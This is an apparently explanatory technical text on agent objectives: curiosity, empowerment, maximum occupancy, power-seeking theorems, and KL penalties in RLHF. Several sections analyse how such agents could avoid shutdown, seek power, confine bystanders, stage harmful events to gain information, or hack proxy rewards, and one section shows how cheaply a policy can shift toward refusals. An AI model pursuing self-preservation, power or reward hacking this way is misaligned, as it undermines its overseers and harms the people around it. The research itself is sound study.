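Avoiding traps is harder for an agent that must also guarantee good performance on a task, whatever its environment is like. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that learn from rewards between 0 and 1 and cannot restart. Such an agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still achieve from its current situation. Because the comparison starts from the current situation, an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if nothing it could do from there would earn more.

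Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven: no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any event either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that from some time on it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about its destruction with even a small fixed probability. They argue that this would be a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

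The proof starts from the assumption that the agent tries some plan only finitely many times. Another computable environment is identical until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so in the second it would also stop trying the plan and would fall short of the best achievable reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every computable plan, including plans that could destroy it. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about one in 23,000.

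Because the theorem applies to any event, it also covers accidents that kill other people. A slightly weaker version holds for agents whose shortfall disappears only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents behave this way even where the No Heaven assumption does not hold. Two of the three agents they review explore by maximising information gain in bursts, so a good measure of knowledge does not remove the danger.

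The theorem applies to asymptotically optimal agents, and a PPO agent with a novelty bonus isn't guaranteed to be one. The theorem also gives no bound on how long destruction would take. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, because it can stop exploring when it expects more exploration to reduce its total reward. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives 0.5, while another gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming. At a discount factor of 0.9, on a scale where receiving 1 forever is worth 1, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the date never comes is 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying and may never get the higher reward.

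Cohen and colleagues propose a third possibility, an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor.

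### Empowerment

A reward for influence needs a way to measure influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated the agent's actions as messages and its later observations as what the receiver hears. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that n actions can carry to the observation that follows them:

E = max I(Aⁿ; S)

Here Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and I is their mutual information, the average amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so the measure depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it.

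If each sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, gives the example of an agent on an endless grid that can stay still or move to one of four neighbouring cells at each step. It can reach 5 cells in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Its empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits over two steps and log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits over five.

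They then added a box. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers the five-step figure nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can't see the pushable box, the figure stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, because the measure counts only control that the agent can perceive.

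An agent that maximises future empowerment has a reason to stay alive, because death reduces empowerment to zero by making all actions have the same effect. But it has no particular reason to learn. A remote control with ten buttons for ten familiar channels gives it log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of influence indefinitely. This is why an empowerment reward favours the responsive display over the informative inspection at Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine.

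Other people's unpredictability lowers such an agent's reward. Suppose the agent has two actions with distinguishable results, which give it one bit of empowerment. If someone else reverses the result at random 11 per cent of the time, its empowerment falls to half a bit. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* describes simulated agents that learned to avoid collisions only because interacting with an agent they couldn't predict lowered their empowerment. Keeping away is harmless, but a more capable agent could achieve the same thing by restricting what the other agent can do, and the reward would favour whichever method preserved more influence.

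### Occupancy and noise

The maximum occupancy principle that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed also favours having many options, but it rewards an agent for using them. At each step the agent receives

α·H(A | s) + β·H(S′ | s, A)

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are in state s, and the second measures how varied the next state is once the agent has acted. With β = 0 and α = 1, an agent on the open grid can earn the entropy of five equally likely actions, which is 2.32 bits. This equals its one-step empowerment, but the agent has to move at random to earn it.

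One-step mutual information equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), so empowerment subtracts the randomness that remains after the agent has acted, while maximum occupancy adds it whenever β is above zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in an environment with four rooms, in one of which the agent moved at random whatever it did. Agents spent more time in the noisy room as β rose. Far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from it and running out of energy would have ended all future variety.

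In the same paper, an agent that moved greedily towards empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source. A maximum occupancy agent wandered through all four rooms when its energy store was full and headed straight for food when its energy was low. Neither agent received any reward for surviving. In a game with a cat, a maximum occupancy mouse led the cat around an obstacle to clear the mouse's way to food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise.

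In an experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the agent was rewarded only for varying its own actions, and it kept the fence open about half the time. With α = β = 1, it was also rewarded for the entropy of the pet's position, and it kept the fence open almost all the time. The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the open fence is not evidence of concern for the pet, because the agent could have earned the same reward from a machine that scattered balls around the room.

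### Power as a by-product

Empowerment makes influence the goal. An agent can also acquire influence because it helps with some other goal, and a theorem in Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, concerns this second case. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in the state, V*(s) is the best return the agent can get from there, and E averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

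The main result rests on a counting argument. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in state A, in state B or shut down, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. The rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so avoiding it is optimal in the other four. With 1,000 alternatives, shutdown would be optimal in only one assignment in 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments with the right symmetries. They apply it to Pac-Man and show that the best policy avoids dying immediately for most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states.

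This result applies to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality requirement and extends the argument to many decision procedures that designers can redirect from one outcome to another. Neither result establishes how often a trained system will seek power.

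The 2019 theorem doesn't directly cover rewards for novelty or information gain, because these depend on the agent's history. But the incentive to stay operational is easier to see with these rewards.

| Objective | What earns reward directly | Value of a screen showing random images | Why the agent would avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | changes in its beliefs | None, once it knows the images are random | It would learn nothing more |
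| Empowerment | being able to affect later observations | None, if it can't affect the images | It would have no influence |
| Maximum occupancy | varied actions and, if β > 0, varied outcomes | Positive if β > 0 | It would collect no more entropy |
| Ordinary task reward | whatever the designers specify | Depends on the task | For most reward functions, a better outcome lies elsewhere |

When influence is only a means to another goal, designers can remove the agent's incentive to gather it with a reward that favours finishing the task and shutting down. An agent rewarded for influence itself still has an incentive to gather it after the task is done.

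### Rewarding a person's empowerment

Some researchers have rewarded an assistant for increasing the influence of the person it helps, rather than its own. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which minimising a human player's empowerment produced hostile behaviour and maximising it produced helpful behaviour. One of those studies, *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* by Du and colleagues (2020), proposed maximising people's empowerment as a way to help them without guessing their goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* by Myers and colleagues (2024) used learned representations to estimate a person's influence where calculating it directly would be impractical.

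Rewarding an assistant for a person's empowerment gives it a reason to behave predictably, because erratic behaviour makes the results of the person's actions harder to predict, which lowers their empowerment. The reward also discourages the assistant from trapping or disabling the person.

But keeping a person's options open can conflict with what they want. Someone with four possible futures has two bits of empowerment, and has none after irreversibly choosing one. An assistant that maximized only the person's empowerment would have a reason to obstruct that choice, even if the person had thought about it for years.

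*When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) reports that in grid worlds with more than one person, assistants that maximised one person's empowerment sometimes reduced a bystander's influence and reward. Suppose an assistant moves a box out of its user's way and into a bystander's doorway. The user can now reach 13 cells instead of 10, a gain of 0.38 bits of empowerment, while the bystander can reach 1 cell instead of 13, a loss of 3.70 bits. The assistant's reward includes only the user's gain. If the bystander's movements had also been making the user's actions less reliable, confining the bystander would increase the assistant's reward further.

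Rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment would prevent this particular move. In the 2025 paper, joint empowerment reduced the harm but somewhat lowered the user's reward. Designers would also have to decide whose influence counts and how much, and the approach was supposed to avoid such value judgements.

### Curiosity as a safeguard

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he suggested that curiosity could make an AI safe. He argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would favour humanity, because a universe with humans is more interesting than one without them. Ring and Orseau had recommended knowledge-seeking agents twelve years earlier for a different reason. They argued that such agents wouldn't deceive themselves.

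The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely leads them to treat the flies well. He also argued that an AI would lose interest in human flourishing once it had learned enough about it, and that leaving society intact may be a less efficient way to study people than dissecting some and simulating the rest.

Musk's argument first requires training to produce the intended kind of curiosity. The experiments with televisions and skulls give little reason to expect that it will. Agents with different novelty rewards pursued quite different things, and none of those rewards measures what people mean by "interesting".

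If training did produce an ideal information-seeker, the theory supports Alexander's point that it would lose interest in people. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain. If its uncertainty about people amounts to a million bits, it can expect to gain at most a million bits from them, however long they survive. People would still do unpredictable things after that, but the remaining unpredictability would be noise to the agent. An agent rewarded for surprise would stay interested longer, but it would gain by making people's lives less predictable.

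The last step of the argument, from interest to protection, is the weakest. Suppose an AI is rewarded for learning which of two equally likely ways a person will respond to an emergency, and such emergencies happen by chance on one day in a thousand. Waiting a day yields 0.001 bits on average, while staging an emergency yields one bit immediately. An agent that has limited time or discounts the future would prefer to stage the emergency unless something else in its objective penalized the harm.

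A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. A far-sighted agent that seeks information would have a reason to keep some people alive while it still had much to learn from them, because killing them all would destroy evidence it could not recover. That reason would hold regardless of how the agent treated them, but only until it could answer its remaining questions from records or simulations.

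## What does a KL penalty make a language model prefer?

A KL penalty encourages a language model to stay close to its reference policy, because departing from it reduces the model's reward. This is roughly the opposite of rewarding an agent for information, which encourages it to seek out what it hasn't seen. The model does best by behaving like the reference policy except where a change raises the proxy reward enough to outweigh the penalty. The increase needed depends on β and on how often the reference policy already produces the new behavior.

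### Deriving the optimum

In RLHF, where a whole response y counts as one action, the optimal policy π* is the exponential tilt. The reward and the penalty average over the same responses, so they combine into

−β·E_π[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))]

Dividing π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) by its sum, Z, then gives the earlier result, β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that if a model can't represent π* exactly, its best policy is the one it can represent with the smallest KL divergence from π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps rather than a single response.

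The objective also penalizes a policy for always giving the same response. If the reference policy gives that response with probability p, the penalty is β·log(1/p). At β = 1, a response with a reference probability of one in a thousand must have a reward above 6.9 to outweigh this penalty.

### Training as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the tilt as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities using evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) measures how strongly the evidence favours each response, and π* is the posterior.

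Suppose the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The reference policy gives two replies equally often, and a classifier puts their chances of being inoffensive at 0.9 and 0.3. When β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, the optimal policy gives them 75 and 25 per cent of the time, which is how often each would appear among the reference policy's inoffensive replies. Lowering β to 0.5 squares each probability, as if two independent classifiers had given the same scores, and the split becomes 90/10. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty produces a modest update, while at the weakest extreme the model treats the evidence as absolute truth.

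Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response or responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, because moving probability from the second-best response to the best always raises expected reward. They acknowledge that someone who asks for a summary may want only the best one, but argue that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is and because methods that compare many samples often beat choosing the most likely output.

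The Bayesian view also separates cases where designers chose a bad target distribution from cases where training failed to reach a good one. Much of the disagreement about whether KL penalties destroy diversity is about which of these has happened.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives the common answer with probability 0.90, the uncommon one with probability 0.099 and the rare one with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5. At β = 1, we multiply each probability by exp(reward/β), which is 1, 2.72 and 148 for the three answers. This gives weights of 0.900, 0.269 and 0.148. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.318, gives the optimal policy.

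| | Common answer (%) | Uncommon answer (%) | Rare answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| β = 2 | 84 | 15 | 1.1 |
| β = 1 | 68 | 20 | 11 |
| β = 0.735 | 41 | 18 | 41 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 93 |

At β = 1, the model still usually gives the answer with no reward, because giving the rare answer every time would earn a reward of 5 but incur a penalty of 6.9. At β = 0.5, the penalty would be only 3.5, so the model gives the rare answer nearly always. This is an improvement if the rare answer deserved its score of 5, but not if the score came from an error in the reward model.

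Halving β therefore changes which answer the model usually gives. The uncommon answer is never the most likely one, because once the penalty is weak enough for it to overtake the common answer, the rare answer has already overtaken both.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. It also depends on the reference policy. Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For the optimal policy to be right 90 per cent of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. A reference policy that is already right 90 per cent of the time needs no reward. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it.

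### What the model inherits

If two answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. When the reward model can't detect a stereotype, a verbal tic or a factual error, removing it earns no extra reward, so the penalty favors keeping it. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever its reward.

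The starting model can matter a great deal. Ziegler and colleagues trained one summariser from the original language model and another from a version that had first learned from example summaries. On Reddit posts, the first copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time and the second 6 per cent. The second often paraphrased badly, for instance by swapping people's names. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and found that 26 of the first model's were accurate, compared with 11 of the second's. Before reinforcement learning, the second model had 8 accurate summaries out of 30. The KL penalty is only part of the explanation, because a different starting model also explores different text and so receives different human feedback.

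### A sign error

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a training run in which a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The intended reward favoured cheerful continuations of a story, and the instructions told human labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. With the sign reversed, the model learned to produce what labelers rated worst, and it soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished.

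"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. The paper doesn't explain how the signs combined. Reversing the whole of r − β·KL once would have rewarded the model for departing from ordinary text, so the KL term most likely changed sign twice and ended up as a penalty again.

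With the reward reversed, the tilt makes the optimal policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(−r(y)/β), which favours text that is both plausible and disliked. In the worked example, an answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times and labelers score at −5 would rise to 11 per cent at β = 1. The penalty kept the text fluent because the reference policy was fluent, but it did not protect the designers' intention, which only the reward expressed. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeler halt training, as Toyota's factory workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

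### Diversity when rewards differ

Designers often want a model to keep many good answers, such as different plots for a story or different approaches to a hard proof. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalised objective often has no diverse optimum to find, even with unlimited computing power. Dividing the tilt for one answer by the tilt for another removes Z and leaves

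log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write two stories, and a reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.01, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring story about 22,000 times as often as the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is about 10⁴³. Reward models rarely give two stories the same score, so under a weak penalty the optimal policy almost always writes the same one.

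The formula also predicts the value of β at which the policy's preference switches from one group of answers to another. In a simulated task, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one group a reward of 0.75 and another, which the reference policy produced less often, a reward of 1. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Juneja and colleagues prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every action the reference policy might take keeps a probability above zero. This is consistent with the example of the two stories, which both have a probability above zero, but a story with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

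When people disagree, RLHF can misrepresent how their preferences are split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces this bias to the KL term and calls the extreme case, in which the minority's preference almost disappears, preference collapse. Under the usual model of human comparisons, if 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the optimal policy gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the split among people. At β = 0.1, it gives A 98 per cent of the time.

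The reference policy can also outweigh the majority's preference. If the reference policy gives B 99 per cent of the time, then at β = 1 the optimal policy gives A only 1.5 per cent of the time, although most people prefer A. The optimal policy is guaranteed to match people's preferences only if the reference policy is uniform and β = 1, which is equivalent to replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. The 2024 paper proposes a regulariser designed to make the policy match people's preferences.

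### Diversity when correct answers tie

Many reasoning models learn from verifiable rewards, where a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Because all correct answers get the same reward, their probabilities relative to each other are the same in the optimal policy as in the reference policy, at every β. If the reference policy uses one valid method 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability.

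Dymetman regards the same property as an ideal. With no penalty, a policy that always gives one correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability over thousands of correct answers. A small penalty favours whichever of these policies is closer to the reference policy. As the penalty coefficient β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its incorrect answers removed. If the reference policy was right 10 per cent of the time, each correct answer becomes ten times as likely. Of all policies that are always right, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy, which is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

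The two positions rest on the same mathematics but differ on what a designer should want. Keeping an uneven ratio is a defect in a model asked to pick 1 or 2 at random, but a filtered model searching for proofs can still do everything the reference policy could.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers often find that reinforcement learning raises a reasoning model's pass@1 but lowers its pass@k for large k. When rewards are binary, the optimum with a KL penalty makes every correct answer more likely than before, so it can't explain this fall. Either there was no penalty, or training didn't reach the optimum.

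### How training loses answers that the optimum keeps

In their clearest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to output a random number, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio, so complete collapse, especially onto 2, also suggests that training itself drifted. A run that happens to sample more 1s may reinforce them more often, and a weak penalty does little to restore the balance.

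*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to expected return and argues that a KL penalty merely opposes it. To see how the pressure builds up, suppose a simple learning rule multiplies every answer's probability by exp(0.1·r) at each update and then rescales the probabilities. If one answer earns 0.1 more reward than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of only 1.01 per update but of about 22,000 after 1,000 updates. Under this rule, the policy after n updates is exactly the tilt with β = 10/n. Training for longer without a penalty therefore has the same effect as lowering β, and stopping early acts as a penalty.

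Another cause, identified by Dymetman, is that a model may be unable to represent the filtered model. In a toy test, an output consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible outputs are correct. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first, but it can still produce correct outputs by repeating the same token.

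| β | Entropy (nats) | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 in 37% of cases, with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 in 97% of cases |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 in 99.6% of cases |

The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats, and it assigns nearly half its probability to the six correct sequences that the trained policy no longer produces. When β is small, any gain in correctness outweighs the penalty for losing variety, and the easiest way for this policy to be always correct is to memorise one sequence. The policy's limitations are only part of the explanation. When Dymetman gave it access to both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model exactly, but training at small β still collapsed.

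### Evidence that the penalty preserves diversity

Removing the penalty would not necessarily help. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn to find paths through a network of nodes. Without a KL penalty, the variety of paths fell throughout training, even after the model had reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training problems. When the starting model was reasonably capable, adding the penalty preserved variety and helped the model with new problems, though it sometimes reduced accuracy. The starting model's ability matters because the penalty preserves whatever that model does, including its mistakes. The main experiments used a one-layer model and a network of 100 nodes, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to large models.

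Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 theorems, using the proof checker Lean to check each proof, and tested it on 200 others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) without a KL penalty greatly improved the success rate of single attempts, but the original model proved more theorems when both had 16 attempts at each. On one theorem, the trained model produced 16 identical proofs. With a strong penalty of β = 0.1, GRPO improved the success rate on fewer theorems, but within 256 attempts the trained model could still prove all but three of the theorems that the original model could sometimes prove.

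*PrAg-PO* (2026), another study of mathematical reasoning, reports that GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) delayed the collapse of training but reached substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the prompts.

These results are consistent with each other if the effect depends on the penalty's strength. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to a varied reference policy and limits improvement. With a weak penalty, the policy can improve more, but small differences in reward, or chance during training, can determine which answers the model keeps producing.

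### Rewarding neglected answers

Designers can also change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. They choose a threshold for a good answer and take as an anchor z the good answer that the reference policy gives most often. Every good answer y then earns

r(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The second part exactly cancels the reference policy's preference, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. With β = 0.1, an answer 15 times rarer than the anchor under the reference policy needs only 0.27 extra reward.

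In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with the adjusted reward gave the two numbers about equally often. The benefit was smaller on creative questions. A model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.88 after ordinary training, and 4.14 after training with the adjusted reward and the usual KL penalty. The standard errors are about 0.24, so the increase with the adjusted reward could be chance. The method also assumes that the designers want all good answers to appear equally often, and it would promote a bad answer as much as a good one if the reward model mistakenly scored the bad one as highly.

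*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. The rarer an outcome is, the more reward it earns each time it occurs, so the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.5 would occur two-thirds and one-third of the time. Adding a KL penalty moves the policy from these proportions towards the reference policy, but the penalty is no longer needed to prevent mode collapse.

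### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is called forward KL. Textbooks often say that minimizing reverse KL fits a single peak of a distribution, while minimizing forward KL covers all of it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this applies when fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A sufficiently flexible model can match the whole distribution by minimizing either.

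Reversing the penalty in reinforcement learning does something else: it changes the optimal policy to

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Applying this to the three answers from the worked example gives a surprising comparison.

| β | Rare answer, reverse (%) | Rare answer, forward (%) | Common answer, reverse (%) | Common answer, forward (%) |
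|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 59 | 84 | 36 |
| 1 | 11 | 80 | 68 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 90 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | almost 100 | 98 | almost 0 | 1.8 |

Forward KL weights each answer by how often the reference policy gives it. It penalises the model for giving a common answer too rarely, but hardly at all for giving a rare one too often, so the rare answer dominates even at β = 2. As β falls, the common answer's probability falls only in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL it falls exponentially. A forward penalty is therefore better at preserving common answers but worse at limiting a rare answer with an undeservedly high score. When answers have equal rewards, both penalties keep them in the same ratio as the reference policy. In the test with 1 and 2, the ordinary forward penalty didn't produce the variety that the adjusted reward did.

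Kruszewski and colleagues used forward KL differently, fixing the filtered model as the target and changing how training measured the trained model's distance from it. The measure is forward KL when a setting, α, is 0, and approaches reverse KL as α nears 1. With forward KL, a correct proof gets a larger reward when the filtered model gives it a higher probability than the trained model does, so training keeps reinforcing correct proofs that the trained model produces too rarely.

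At α = 0.25, the model solved more theorems within 256 attempts than any other method tested, and it was still considerably better than the original model at single attempts. At α ≥ 0.995, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, usually with somewhat better coverage. Models that drew on a wider range of earlier theorems tended to solve more problems in 256 attempts and fewer in one. The evidence comes from one base model and one kind of task, and the test set has only 200 theorems, so a difference of one percentage point is two theorems.

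Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a remedy for falling pass@k. Dymetman's toy example shows a drawback of one alternative, forward KL. Among policies that condition only on the previous token, the one closest to the filtered model in forward KL is correct 39 per cent of the time, barely better than the starting model's 35 per cent. It can still produce every correct sequence, but not without also producing many incorrect ones.

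### Why changes gather in a few tokens

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its KL divergence is the sum of the expected divergence at each token, given the tokens before it. If a few tokens determine the score, changing only those tokens usually raises it with the smallest KL penalty.

Suppose a model reasons for 1,000 tokens and then answers yes or no, and the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer. Raising the probability of "yes" to 99 per cent adds 0.64 nats to the KL divergence, however long the reasoning is. Shifting the model's next-token distribution by 0.05 nats at one in ten reasoning tokens would add 5 nats. If the reward depends only on the final word, the penalty favours changing the answer and leaving the reasoning as it was.

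*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses this shortcut in models that learn without an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is rewarded if its answer matches the majority answer. The model can therefore earn full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong, and changing only the answer adds little to the KL penalty. The paper proposes leaving the answer tokens out of both the policy gradient and the KL penalty, so that the reward trains only the reasoning.

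The paper then proves that collapsing the reasoning to force agreement incurs a large penalty. If the collapse changes a fixed fraction of the tokens, and each change adds at least c to the penalty, the total penalty grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The paper concludes that its method prevents collapse onto one answer and makes the model improve its reasoning.

The proof assumes that collapse requires changes throughout the text, but a single early token can redirect everything after it. Suppose the reference policy opens 1 per cent of its responses with an apology, and always declines to help after apologising. Raising that share to 99 per cent produces a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, whether the refusal is ten tokens long or five hundred, because the model continues after the opening just as the reference policy would. Similarly, if the reference policy already has a stock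 line of reasoning that leads to the majority answer, a model can switch to it at the start and add almost no KL divergence afterwards.

When a change affects every token, its total KL penalty grows with the length of the response. A clearer style that adds 0.01 nats of KL divergence per token adds 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. At β = 0.1, the style must raise the reward by 0.1 in the short response and by 1 in the long one to offset the penalty. If the reward model adds the same reward for clarity at both lengths, the penalty can leave long answers in the old style while short ones improve, or make the language model prefer shorter answers.

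## Does a KL penalty prevent reward hacking?

A KL penalty can limit reward hacking, but it doesn't correct the proxy reward. Using one assumes that the proxy is accurate near the reference policy and becomes inaccurate further away. That assumption fails if the model can reach very large errors in the proxy without moving far from the reference policy, or if the proxy already ranks responses wrongly near it.

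### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to raise the score of one of these models, which served as the proxy reward.

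The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true reward from reinforcement learning followed

R = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results for each proxy. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1). By this formula, the model has lost everything it gained once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher.

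Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With this method, the gain followed d(a − b·d). They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach its peak, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe divergence for the other.

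Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A heavier penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the true reward. It could therefore prevent true reward from falling after its peak, but it didn't make the peak higher. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

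*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true reward. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

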